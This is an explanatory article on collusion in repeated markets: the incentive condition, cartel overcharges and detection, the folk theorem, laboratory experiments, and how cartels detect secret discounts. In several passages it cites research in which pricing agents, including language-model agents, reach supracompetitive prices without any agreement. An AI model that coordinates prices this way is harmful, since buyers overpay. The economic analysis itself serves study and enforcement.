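# Collusion in Repeated Markets: How It Arises, How It Is Detected and How It Can Be Prevented

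## What collusion is and how it is measured

Collusion is conduct by which rival firms keep prices away from the competitive level. It lasts because each firm expects the others to respond if it stops colluding. In familiar cases, sellers keep prices high. Competition authorities prosecute firms that agree to do this, and researchers have recently also found high prices in simulated markets where software sets prices without any agreement.

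Two filling stations stand on opposite sides of a road. Both buy fuel at 1.00 a litre and sell it at 1.50, and drivers split evenly between them. If one station drops its price to 1.49, it earns a cent less on each litre but takes nearly all of the other's customers. The other can respond with 1.48, and the two can keep undercutting each other. If the fuel is identical and drivers care only about price, the undercutting stops near cost. Most real sellers keep some customers when a rival is slightly cheaper, because of habit or because the seller is closer, so their prices stop falling at a somewhat higher level.

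The resting point is the *competitive price*, or Nash price, at which no firm gains by changing its own price when the firms compete only once. The *monopoly price* maximises the firms' joint profit, and is what a single owner of both stations would charge. A *supracompetitive price* is any price above the competitive one, whatever its cause.

Two stations that compete every day have a reason to keep their prices at 1.50. If one cuts its price today (a *deviation*), the other may cut its own tomorrow (a *punishment*), and if the punishment costs more than the deviation earns, neither station cuts. Collusion is *explicit* if the owners communicated and agreed to keep prices up, and a group of rivals that colludes this way is a *cartel*. It is *tacit* if the owners never spoke and each simply expects the other to match any cut. Drivers pay the same in both cases, but under competition law,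 legality depends mostly on whether there was an agreement.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes a clear case of explicit collusion in *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026). The country had only four main suppliers of a certain type of galvanised steel water tank, used in schools and hospitals. From 2005 to 2012 they met in secret, marked each customer A, B or C according to which supplier would "have" it, and moved from agreed discounts to fixed price lists. They used the rising price of steel to disguise the collusion.

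The rise in steel prices helped hide the tank makers' collusion, because makers who had never met would also have raised their prices. Similar prices, or prices that rise in the same week, are therefore not evidence of collusion by themselves. An investigator has to ask what the firms would have charged without collusion, and how each would have responded if another had stopped colluding.

Buyers collude too. Suppose two sawmills buy logs from the same forest owners. Each could get more logs by offering a little more, and that rivalry raises the price. If the mills hold their offers down together, the analysis above applies in reverse: the collusive price is below the competitive one, a deviation is a higher offer, a punishment is a period of high offers, and the forest owners bear the loss. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives a financial version, in which two traders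 know what an asset is worth and every order moves the price against them both. When they compete, each orders 0.71 units per unit of the asset's value. If they maximised their joint profit, each would order 0.53 units and earn an eighth more than when they compete.

### The two-seller market used in experiments

Most experiments on pricing algorithms use the same small simulated market. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) used it to study Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation by trial and error. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents built on language models into the same market. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) tests several kinds of algorithm against one another under the same type of demand.

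Two sellers set prices at the same moment, see the result, and repeat, often for hundreds of periods. Each unit costs 1 to supply. A buyer takes seller 1's product, seller 2's product or nothing, and seller 1's share of the buyers is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

The 2 represents product quality, and the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 controls how different the two products seem to buyers. The smaller it is, the more customers a seller wins with a given price cut. Demand shifts smoothly towards the cheaper seller, whereas in the identical-fuel example the cheaper seller gets all of it.

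The competitive price is 1.473, because at that price neither seller can earn more by changing its own price alone. Each seller serves 47% of buyers and earns 0.473 × 0.471, or 0.223. A seller that cut its price by 0.10 while the other stayed at 1.473 would raise its share to 57%, but its profit would fall to 0.213. If it raised its price by 0.10 instead, it would earn 0.214.

Calculus gives the same answer. A seller acting alone maximizes its profit when its margin times the share of buyers it does *not* serve equals 0.25, as it does with a margin of 0.473 and an unserved share of 0.529. A single owner of both products gains nothing when customers switch between them, so the relevant share is only the buyers who buy neither. The condition then holds at a price of 1.925, where 27% of buyers buy neither product (0.925 × 0.270 = 0.25) and each product earns 0.337. If buyers had to buy one of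 the products, the joint owner could always earn more by raising prices, and the monopoly price would be infinite, as *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out.

These benchmarks apply only to this market. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) puts the competitive price at about 1.37 and the monopoly price at about 2.00 when a third seller is added and the other settings stay the same. The extra seller therefore widens the gap between the two prices that collusion could exploit.

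To compare results across markets, researchers use a *profit index*, which places profit on a scale from the competitive level (0) to the monopoly level (1):

$$\text{profit index} = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

Suppose both sellers charge 1.60. Each serves 45.4% of buyers and earns 0.272, so the index is (0.272 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or 0.43.

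| | Price | Share of buyers per seller | Profit per seller | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.473 | 47% | 0.223 | 0 |
| Both charge 1.60 | 1.600 | 45% | 0.272 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly price | 1.925 | 36% | 0.337 | 1 |

Sellers who charge 1.60 are only 28% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but they already earn 43% of the extra profit. Profit rises fastest just above the competitive price and levels off near the monopoly price, but the incentive to undercut does not level off. A seller that drops to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.925 earns about 0.41 for that period, while the rival earns 0.20.

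The profit index measures an outcome, so, like similar prices, it can suggest collusion where there is none. If both sellers' unit cost rises from 1.00 to 1.20, the competitive price rises to about 1.65 without any coordination. An observer who missed the cost increase and still used a cost of 1.00 would compute a profit index of 0.58. Sellers also follow each other's price changes without colluding. Tran and Yu calculate that, between the competitive and the monopoly price, a seller interested only in this period's profit responds to a rival's price cut of 0.10 by cutting its own price by roughly 0.04.

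In a simulation the researcher knows the costs, so that error cannot arise, but researchers still disagree about what counts as collusion. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as learning algorithms producing supracompetitive outcomes without human design. Tran and Yu also require enforcement, meaning that a high price is collusive only if a rival would respond to a price cut strongly enough to make the cut unprofitable. For example, one of Tran and Yu's agents, a small language model with no training in the market, charged far more than the monopoly price and did not react when its rival cut its price. It earned 13% of the competitive profit, which gives a profit index of −1.69. Its customers overpaid, but there was no collusion, so a remedy aimed at coordination would not have helped them. The broad definition is enough to establish whether customers are worse off,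 but explaining why requires the narrow one.

### How much cartels overcharge

The usual measure of harm from real cartels is the *overcharge*, the percentage by which the cartel's price exceeds what buyers would have paid without it. In the two-seller market, a perfect cartel would overcharge by 31%, with a price of 1.925 instead of 1.473. Outside a simulation, nobody can observe what the price would have been without the cartel, so every overcharge figure is an estimate.

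Boyer and Kotchoni (2015), in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?*, analyzed 1,119 cartel episodes from a database the economist John Connor assembled from earlier studies. The overcharge estimates range from 0% to 1,800%, with a mean of 45.5% and a median of 23%. Much of the gap between the mean and the median comes from a few very large estimates. Among episodes with an overcharge above zero, leaving out the top 5% lowers the mean from 49% to 32%. Overcharges average 56% for international cartels and 34% for domestic ones.

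The estimates vary partly because cartels differ and partly because of the methods used. Many researchers compare the cartel's price with the price before or after, or in another market, and attribute the whole difference to the cartel, so even a rise in the price of steel would count as overcharge. Journals may also be more likely to publish striking results, and about a third of the episodes involve no admission or formal finding of guilt.

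Boyer and Kotchoni tried to remove these effects. They separated features of the cartel (how long it lasted, where it operated) from features of the study (the estimation method, the type of publication), estimated how much the study's features shift the reported figure, and removed that part. The corrected mean and median were both about 16%. That is probably a better guide to an ordinary cartel than the raw mean, but it isn't a direct measurement, because they fitted the correction on the range of estimates they judged most reliable and then extended it to the rest, including the extremes. It falls within the 10% to 20% that the CMA reports as typical for cartels, based on research cited by the OECD. In the same research, rigged bids raised prices by as much as 60%.

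An overcharge also does not measure the harm to customers who stop buying because of the higher price. In the two-seller market, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price cuts the share of buyers who buy anything from 94% to 73%. The buyers who drop out, about a fifth of the total, pay no overcharge but lose the benefit they would have had from buying.

### How many cartels authorities catch

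Estimating the total harm from cartels requires knowing how many exist, but authorities see only those they catch. The CMA writes that fewer than one fifth are ever detected. The figure traces to *A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011), which uses a method from ecology. Biologists trap animals, mark them, release them and count how many marked ones turn up in later traps. Ormosi treated the 492 firms that the European Commission had caught, in 110 cases up to 2005, as the marked animals. Of these firms, 94 were repeat offenders. The paper uses the pattern of recaptures to estimate the Commission's chance of catching a colluding firm in a given year. The estimate was under 20% in all but three years and often below 10%.

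But that is a yearly rate, not the share of cartels ever caught. If an authority had a steady 15% chance of catching a cartel each year, a cartel that ran for six years would face a 62% chance of discovery (1 − 0.85⁶). Ormosi's summary nevertheless gives the figure as less than one fifth of all cartels, and others have repeated that wording. The data also cover only firms caught at least once, as the CMA acknowledges in a footnote. Firms that are never caught are presumably harder to catch, so Ormosi reads the yearly rates as upper bounds.

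An older method uses how long known cartels lasted to estimate the probability that a cartel is detected in a given year. It assumes that if most of them ended early, authorities must find cartels quickly. Bryant and Eckard (1991) applied it to 184 American convictions and estimated a probability of 13% to 17% a year. *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) collects later estimates by this and other methods, which range from 10% to 23% a year, and adds an estimate of 18% to 31% for Peru.

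Cartels can end because the authorities find them or because they collapse by themselves. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us...*, show that durations can be used to estimate only the combined chance of either, which they put at about 17% a year. If cartels in one country never collapsed and the authority found 17% of them each year, it would eventually catch every one. If 16% collapsed each year in another country and the authority found 1%, it would catch about 6% of them. The discovered cartels in both countries would show the same pattern of durations, so no amount of such data could distinguish the two. Economists, including Harrington by his own admission, had for years quoted the combined figure as a detection rate.

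Davies and Ormosi measure the harm from cartels rather than the number of cartels, and include the harm that enforcement deters. In their cautious simulations, detected harm is at most a sixth of the total, and undetected harm is at least twice detected harm. This implies that authorities detect at most a third of the harm that cartels actually cause, but the estimate depends on assumptions about unobserved cartels.

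Estimates of national harm have the same gap. The CMA estimates that bid rigging costs British taxpayers £1 billion a year, assuming that it affects 2% of some £400 billion of public purchasing and raises prices by 20%. If it affects 5% of purchasing, the cost could reach £3.5 billion.

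## Why a firm does not undercut its partners

No court will enforce an agreement to fix prices, so even a cartel has to rely on the threat of punishment to stop its members from undercutting each other. Economists can state the exact condition under which that threat is enough. This condition explains a good deal about which markets are prone to collusion, but much less about in which of those markets firms will actually collude.

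### The incentive condition

Suppose a seller earns $\pi_C$ per period while everyone keeps to the collusive price, $\pi_D$ in the one period when it undercuts the others, and $\pi_N$ per period when everyone charges the competitive price. Suppose also that every seller keeps to the collusive price until someone deviates, then charges the competitive price forever. A strategy in which a deviation sets off a punishment is called a *trigger strategy*, and this version, in which the punishment never ends, is called the *grim trigger*.

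The discount factor δ converts later profit into its value today. If only interest matters, δ is 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate per period. If the market might also disappear before the next period, δ is lower.

A seller that never deviates earns $\pi_C$ now, $\delta\pi_C$ next period, $\delta^2\pi_C$ the period after, and so on, which adds up to $\pi_C/(1-\delta)$. A seller that deviates today earns $\pi_D$ once and the competitive profit ever after, or $\pi_D + \delta\pi_N/(1-\delta)$ in total. Deviating does not pay if

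$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_D - \pi_C}{\pi_D - \pi_N}$$

The numerator is the one-period gain from deviating. The denominator is that same gain plus $\pi_C - \pi_N$, the loss in each period of punishment.

The threat also has to be credible. Returning to the competitive price is credible because, by definition, no firm can gain by charging a different price while its rivals charge that one. And there must be no last period that everyone knows about. If two filling stations both knew they would close on 31 December, neither could punish a cut made that day, so both would cut. Then neither would have anything to lose by cutting on the 30th, and the same reasoning rules out collusion on every earlier day.

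*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the condition for sustaining collusion among sellers of identical goods. When n sellers share a collusive profit of π, each earns π/n. A seller that undercuts by a cent takes all of π, and competitive profit is zero, so the threshold discount factor is (π − π/n)/π, or 1 − 1/n. That is 0.50 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four. Each extra seller shrinks the individual shares, which raises the gain from taking the whole market and lowers the value of continuing to collude.

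Expressed as an interest rate per period, R, the same threshold is R ≤ 1/(n − 1). Two sellers could collude at any rate up to 100% per period, and ten at any rate up to 11%. At 1% a month, a hundred sellers who reset prices monthly could hold the monopoly price. Collusion on that scale is not expected in practice, so ordinary impatience probably isn't what keeps most markets competitive. The calculation assumes that everyone sees a price cut at once, that no new seller enters, and that the sellers have already settled on a price. These assumptions usually fail before the interest-rate condition does. Unseen price cuts are a big enough problem to be treated separately.

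The condition applies equally to the two-seller market used in the experiments on algorithms. There the best deviation from the monopoly price of 1.925 is the cut to about 1.66, and with profits taken to one more decimal place the threshold is

$$\frac{0.4117 - 0.3375}{0.4117 - 0.2229} = \frac{0.0742}{0.1888} = 0.39$$

This threshold is below the 0.50 for identical goods because a deviation raises profit by only 22% instead of doubling it. The punishment is also milder, since competing sellers still earn some profit, and on its own this would raise the threshold. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that, in general, this kind of product differentiation could either help or hinder collusion.

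Less patient sellers can still collude at a lower price. If both charge 1.60, each earns 0.2725. The best deviation is a price of about 1.53, which earns 0.2777, and the threshold falls to roughly 0.10. When goods are identical, however, the gain from undercutting and the loss from a price war both grow in proportion to the collusive profit, so sellers who cannot sustain the monopoly price cannot sustain any price above cost.

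### What helps and what hurts collusion

Most market features that affect collusion do so by changing one of the quantities in the condition. The examples below start from two sellers of identical goods, for whom the threshold is 0.50.

*Frequency of sales.* If the sellers compete only every T periods, punishment comes later and the condition becomes $\delta^T \ge 1/2$. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, they can collude if sales are six months apart (0.53) but not seven (0.48). The same condition applies if they sell every month but can change their prices only every T months. A large buyer can make collusion harder by placing fewer, bigger orders. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government buying vaccines in bulk.

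*Entry and demand.* Suppose that each period there is a 25% chance that a newcomer enters and drives the price down to cost for that period. The incumbents then have less future profit to protect, so the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises to 0.57. If instead demand shrinks by 10% a period, the minimum rises to 0.56. With both, it rises to 0.63, so sellers with a discount factor of 0.60 could keep colluding under either condition alone but not under both.

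*Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2022) uses evidence from American courts and European agencies to estimate the two sides of the condition for the vitamin cartels of the 1990s. The incentive to collude on vitamin C was probably negative by 1995, the year that cartel collapsed. For vitamin A, vitamin E and beta carotene, it stayed positive until the authorities prosecuted in 1999. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course*, an account of the study, attributes the collapse to new entrants and falling demand, and reports the researchers' view that the cartel might have survived either one alone. The condition separates the cartel that broke up from the three that did not, although four cartels studied after the event are a small test.

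Growing demand should help collusion for the same reason that shrinking demand hurts it, but European regulators have often treated growth as an obstacle to it. Ivaldi and colleagues reconcile the two views by pointing out that growing markets attract entrants, so the net effect depends on how hard entry is.

*Unequal costs.* Suppose buyers will pay up to 2.00 and two sellers have unit costs of 1.00 and 1.20. If they split the market evenly at 2.00, the lower-cost seller earns 0.50 per buyer in the market. By undercutting slightly, it could take the whole market for one period and earn 1.00 per buyer. In the price war that follows, it would still earn 0.20 per buyer by selling just below its rival's cost. Its threshold is (1.00 − 0.50)/(1.00 − 0.20), or 0.625. If the cost gap were above 0.50, the lower-cost seller would earn more in the price war than from an even split.

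The sellers can ease the problem by giving the lower-cost seller more of the market, but this helps only up to a point, because a smaller share makes the other seller more tempted to cheat. Here the best split gives the lower-cost seller 56% and lowers the threshold to 0.56, still above the 0.50 for sellers with equal costs. Low-cost sellers also tend to want a lower collusive price, so sellers with different costs may find it harder to reach an agreement.

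Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed in 1990 that meeting in several markets helps firms collude when the markets differ. If two firms meet in two identical markets, the extra contact doesn't help, because a firm that meant to cheat would cheat in both at once, doubling both the gain and the punishment. Suppose instead that two firms have one market to themselves and share a second, equally profitable one with a third firm. All three have a discount factor of 0.60, which is too low to sustain collusion in the three-firm market alone (the threshold is 0.67). But the two firms can give the third 40% of that market, just enough to keep it from cheating, and take 30% each. Each of the two then earns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 of a market's profit per period, worth 0.8/(1 − 0.6) = 2 in total, which is exactly what it would get by cheating in both markets at once. Colluding is worth more than cheating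 in the two-firm market, and this surplus offsets the shortfall in the three-firm market.

*Booms.* Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued in 1986 that collusion is most fragile when demand is high, because undercutting then captures unusually large sales while the punishment falls in periods that are only average. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) uses a market with two sellers who have no costs, where demand is low or high with equal probability each period. The monopoly price is 3 when demand is low and 5 when it is high, which yields joint profits of 9 and 25. In a boom, undercutting a price of 5 gains a seller 12.5, while the price war that follows costs it an average of 8.5 per period. Undercutting is therefore profitable unless δ is at least 0.595. Less patient sellers have to charge less in booms to reduce the temptation, and when δ is below 0.583 the boom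 price is lower than the slump price. At a δ of 0.55, they can still sustain a price of 3 in a slump but only about 1.70 in a boom. If booms and slumps follow a predictable cycle, collusion is hardest to sustain when demand is still high but has begun to fall.

### Shorter and harsher punishments

Punishing a seller forever is convenient in a proof, but in practice one misunderstanding would end collusion permanently. Sellers could instead compete for a while and then return to the high price. However, a short spell of ordinary competition is a weak deterrent and would stop only patient sellers from undercutting.

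Dilip Abreu showed in the 1980s that a punishment can be short and strong if it pushes profits below the competitive level. Sellers would normally have no reason to take part in a punishment that costs them so much, so Abreu makes the return to the high price depend on everyone taking part. In the two-seller market, for example, both could sell at cost (1.00) for one period after a deviation and then return to the monopoly price of 1.925. A seller that refused and charged its best price, about 1.32, would earn 0.07 that period instead of nothing, but the punishment would start again and delay the return. Any seller with a discount factor above about 0.20 would rather accept the punishment.

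| Response to a deviation from 1.925 | Lowest discount factor that deters it |
|---|---|
| Competitive price for one period | 0.65 |
| Competitive price for two periods | 0.45 |
| Competitive price for ever | 0.39 |
| Sales at cost for one period, then back to 1.925 | 0.22 |

One period of pricing at cost deters undercutting more than a permanent return to ordinary competition does. This does not work for identical goods, because their competitive price already equals cost and a seller can avoid a loss by not selling. In practice, punishments can also target the firm that undercut. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted company's ships.

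### The folk theorem

If collusion at the monopoly price is stable, many other outcomes are too. James Friedman proved in 1971 that a grim trigger can support any feasible outcome in which every seller earns more than its competitive profit, provided the sellers are patient enough. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended this in 1986, under mild conditions, to feasible outcomes that give each seller more than the lowest profit its rivals could force on it, which may be below the competitive profit. Game theorists call these results the *folk theorem* because versions circulated before anyone published a proof. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, state the theorem in general form as the result that sufficiently patient players can sustain any payoff that is feasible and individually rational.

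The theory is so general that it hardly predicts anything. In the two-seller market with a discount factor of 0.9, both sellers could charge 1.925 for ever, or 1.60, or 1.50. They could take turns being the cheaper one. They could also compete every day, since charging the competitive price regardless of history is stable too. Economists have often dealt with this by assuming that firms reach the most profitable stable outcome, but the theorem does not justify that assumption.

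The theorem does not explain how sellers reach an outcome either. A trigger strategy works only if each seller knows what counts as a deviation and expects the others to punish it, and the theory assumes this shared understanding. It also gives communication little role. Fonseca and Normann (2012) point out in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* that the set of stable outcomes is often the same whether or not firms can communicate, although communication is central to the law.

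### Experiments with people

Since theory leaves the outcome open, economists have run experiments in which people play repeated games. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested the effect of the discount factor directly by pairing 266 New York University students in a prisoner's dilemma. If both defected, each got 25 points. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 12. If both cooperated, each got 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session. In the incentive condition, 50 is the deviation profit and 25 is the competitive profit. After each round, a computer continued the game with a probability of 1/2 or 3/4, which served as the discount factor. When a game ended, the students got new partners, and each played between 23 and 77 games.

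| Points if both cooperate | Chance of another round | Threshold from the condition | Trust needed | Cooperated in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | never enough | 10% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 72% | 19% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 38% | 39% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 81% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 27% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 16% | 85% |

In the top row, where the condition fails, students learned to defect, and cooperation fell from 29% to about 6%. Satisfying the condition did not guarantee cooperation. With 32 points and a 0.75 chance of another round, cooperation was stable in theory, but only a quarter of first moves were cooperative.

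The "trust needed" column may explain why. The incentive condition assumes that a player is sure the other will cooperate until someone defects. A real player who cooperates might meet someone who always defects, and would then lose 13 points in the first round. The column shows the minimum probability of meeting a cooperator that makes cooperating worthwhile. Few students cooperated when it was 81%, and nearly all did when it was 16%.

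The pattern in the table emerged only as students played more games. In their first game, those in the 40-point sessions cooperated less when the game was likely to last longer (37% against 54%). Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey found the same effect of experience across 15 papers with 2,415 participants. By the seventh game, 14% cooperated in the first round when the condition failed and 49% when it held, though the latter rate varied widely. The condition is therefore much more useful for ruling out collusion than for predicting it.

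Trust is harder to sustain with more sellers, because each has to be confident about all the others. In *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001), participants chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three produced roughly the competitive quantity, and groups of four or five never colluded and often produced more than that. More time to learn did not lead to lasting collusion among four sellers when Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran such markets for 1,200 periods, although pairs became increasingly collusive.

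Unlike those participants, the 168 students in Fonseca and Normann's experiment could communicate for part of the game. They set whole-number prices from 0 to 100 for an identical good that cost nothing to make. The seller with the lowest price served all 300 simulated buyers, and sellers tied at that price split them. Each group first played without communication, then played a second part in which its members could exchange typed messages for one minute before every period. Each part lasted at least 20 periods, after which each further period had a 5/6 chance of taking place.

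| Sellers | Threshold (1 − 1/n) | Average selling price without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

If the 5/6 chance serves as the discount factor, the condition implies that four sellers could have sustained a price of 100 without talking, but they ended up close to cost. It also implies that eight sellers should have failed to collude even with chat, yet they kept the price above 50 on average. The guaranteed 20 periods may partly explain the eight-seller result, because early on more periods remained than the 5/6 chance implies, and the eight-seller price did fall to about 39 in the last five periods. Still, all 24 groups charged more once they could talk.

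Sellers who could chat still struggled to restore collusion after it broke down. When all four sellers charged 100, they did so again in the next period 95% of the time. After the price fell below 99, they returned to 100 in the next period only 9% of the time.

Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, found that prices rose only slightly when firms exchanged hard information, which others can verify, but substantially when they exchanged soft information.

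Prices stayed high after groups stopped talking. Fonseca and Normann let six other groups of four chat in the first part and then switched the chat off. These groups then charged 67 on average, compared with 6 for groups of four that had not yet talked. Practice alone does not explain the difference, because groups that never talked charged about 3 in the first part and 6 in the second. If real cartels behave this way, the price after a cartel breaks up is still partly collusive, and an investigator who uses it as the competitive benchmark will underestimate the overcharge.

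Talking raised the price most for four sellers (by 75) and least for two (by 43), who were already doing fairly well without talking. The evidence for this pattern is thin, because there were only six groups of each size. The difference between two and four sellers is borderline, and the larger groups do not differ reliably from the pairs. But the pattern would help explain why prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very unequal size, as Davies and Olczak report, even though collusion should be easier with fewer sellers. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) argues that two firms in a market that suits collusion may already get high prices tacitly, and so have little reason to risk forming a cartel. Firms in a larger group need to talk, which exposes them to prosecution.

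## How cartels police secret cheating

Filling stations post their prices where rivals can read them, but a company that sells feed additives or steel by the tonne negotiates each price in private, so its partners in a cartel may never see a discount. If their sales fall, they cannot tell whether a partner undercut them or customers needed less that month. The incentive condition assumes that sellers notice every deviation and respond in the next period, and organised cartels work hard to make that true.

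### Inferring discounts from lost customers

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated collusion as a problem of information. A secret discount is useful only if customers hear of it, and each customer who does may tell a rival. If each discount has a 1% chance of leaking, a seller that offers discounts to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being found out, and with 1,000 customers a leak is almost certain. Stigler therefore expected cartels to hold their price with many small buyers even while losing control of it with a few large ones. Governments are an exception among large buyers when they open sealed bids in public, because this helps bidding rings by exposing any member that cheats.

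When large buyers keep quiet, sellers have to watch where customers go. In one of Stigler's examples, ten equal sellers share 100 buyers, and each buyer normally returns to its usual seller 90% of the time. A seller suspects a rival only if it loses unusually many customers and that rival gains unusually many of them. Stigler set the threshold for suspicion at a level that would be reached by chance about one time in ten. A cheat could stay below it and still take an extra 5.4% of average sales from each of its nine rivals, or about 50% in total. If the nine compared their records, that total would fall to about 29%. Pooling records therefore helps considerably, but one of the sellers supplying them may be the cheat.

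Cartel members can also detect cheating more reliably by watching for longer. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares them to a gambler who suspects an unfair die. If the gambler should lose 30% of rounds, losing at least 20 out of 50 is unremarkable, because it happens by chance about 8% of the time. Losing at least 40 out of 100 happens about 2% of the time, and losing at least 400 out of 1,000 practically never happens. A cartel member can wait for this much certainty, but the cheat keeps the extra profit in the meantime.

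Stigler had only fragments of evidence. The most direct was the prices that American buyers paid for eight steel products in 1939. Cold-rolled strip sold for an average of 8.8% below list price, with large differences between transactions, while cold-finished bars sold for 0.9% below, with much smaller differences. Across the eight products, the correlation between the average discount and the spread of prices is 0.91. Stigler read the spread as a sign of poor information, which encourages cheating. But discounts that only some buyers receive also widen the spread, so the correlation would probably be high even if information played no part.

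### Price wars when nobody has cheated

Sellers who cannot tell cheating from bad luck can deter cheating by punishing bad results whatever their cause. If they ignored bad results, cheaters would go unpunished. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models this strategy. Firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which falls when someone overproduces but also when demand is weak. They agree on a *trigger price*. If the market price drops below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume colluding.

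A simpler version, familiar from Jean Tirole's 1988 textbook, has two firms selling identical goods. In each period there is a probability a that demand vanishes. Otherwise the firms split the monopoly profit π. Each sees only its own sales, so a firm that sells nothing doesn't know whether demand vanished or its partner undercut it. Either way, both firms price at cost for the next T periods and then go back to the monopoly price. (The partner knows that the war is coming, because it has either sold nothing as well or done the undercutting.) If V is the value of the cartel to one firm while it is colluding, then

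$$V = (1-a)\left(\frac{\pi}{2} + \delta V\right) + a\,\delta^{T+1} V$$

A firm that undercuts earns all of π if there is demand, but it starts a war for certain, so it can expect $(1-a)\pi + \delta^{T+1}V$. Setting V at least equal to this and rearranging gives the condition for collusion:

$$2(1-a)\,\delta + (2a-1)\,\delta^{T+1} \ge 1$$

With a = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.97 for a one-period price war and 1.04 for a two-period war, so two periods are enough. A firm's share of the cartel is then worth 3.84π, 15% less than the 4.5π it would be worth if the firms never had to fight. A permanent price war would also deter cheating, but it would reduce the cartel's value by 47%, because bad luck would eventually set it off.

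| Chance that demand vanishes | Shortest war that deters cheating | Share of periods at war | Value lost to wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 periods | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2 periods | 17% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 2 periods | 29% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 4 periods | 55% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 8 periods | 76% | 67% |

The top row shows the case from the previous section, where firms need the threat but never carry it out. As bad luck becomes more common, wars happen more often and eventually have to last longer. If the probability of bad luck is above 0.44, no war is long enough to deter cheating at this discount factor.

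In the model, no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this. When the price falls, each firm can infer that weak demand was the cause, but they start a price war anyway. If they didn't, firms could undercut the others next time without risking punishment, and collusion would collapse. Recurring price wars may therefore be what keeps a cartel going. Green and Porter used this point to attack a common view in competition policy, that such wars showed a cartel was failing and regulators could leave the market alone.

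The model fits only stable industries whose members watch the same imperfect signal and cannot punish one firm without punishing all. Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s came close to meeting these conditions. The railways ran a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee before federal law prohibited such agreements.

In a separate 1983 study, Porter tested the idea on the committee's weekly prices and quantities from 1880 to 1886. He rejected the explanation that changes in demand and cost alone drove the price movements, in favour of one in which the railways also switched between collusion and competition. In an example with parameters close to Porter's estimates, Green and Porter calculate that collusion had a 2.5% chance of breaking down in any week and that a price war lasted ten weeks. At those rates, there would be about one price war a year, and the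 railways would spend a fifth of all weeks in one.

Evidence of switching does not establish its cause. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compared Green and Porter's explanation with Rotemberg and Saloner's theory that booms strain collusion, and found some support for Green and Porter's. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, added grain prices from Chicago and New York to Porter's model. Grain could also travel by the Great Lakes and canals, and the cartel's unstable periods coincided with unusually low rates on those routes. If cheap shipping set off the price wars, the railways were responding partly to competition they could see, whereas Green and Porter's explanation depends on changes in demand that the cartel could not observe.

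### Quotas and compensation

Price wars hurt every cartel member, including those that didn't cheat, so a cartel whose members can meet has reason to look for a less costly way to prevent cheating. Stigler thought fixed market shares were probably the most efficient method, because a seller gains nothing from a secret discount if it has to hand back the extra sales. But payments between rivals and matching output records leave evidence.

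A general price war may also fail to deter cheating when buyers need a fixed amount whatever the price. In Green and Porter's model, overproduction lowers a price that everyone sees, but in these markets a secret discount only moves sales from one seller to another. Suppose two sellers' shares vary by chance around 50%, and they agree to start a price war whenever either share passes 60%. A small secret discount makes the cheat more likely to pass 60% and the other seller less likely to, by about the same amount. The chance of a war hardly changes, so the threat doesn't deter small discounts. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) showed that punishments which fall equally on everyone fail in markets like this, and that a cartel can succeed if members above their quota compensate those below.

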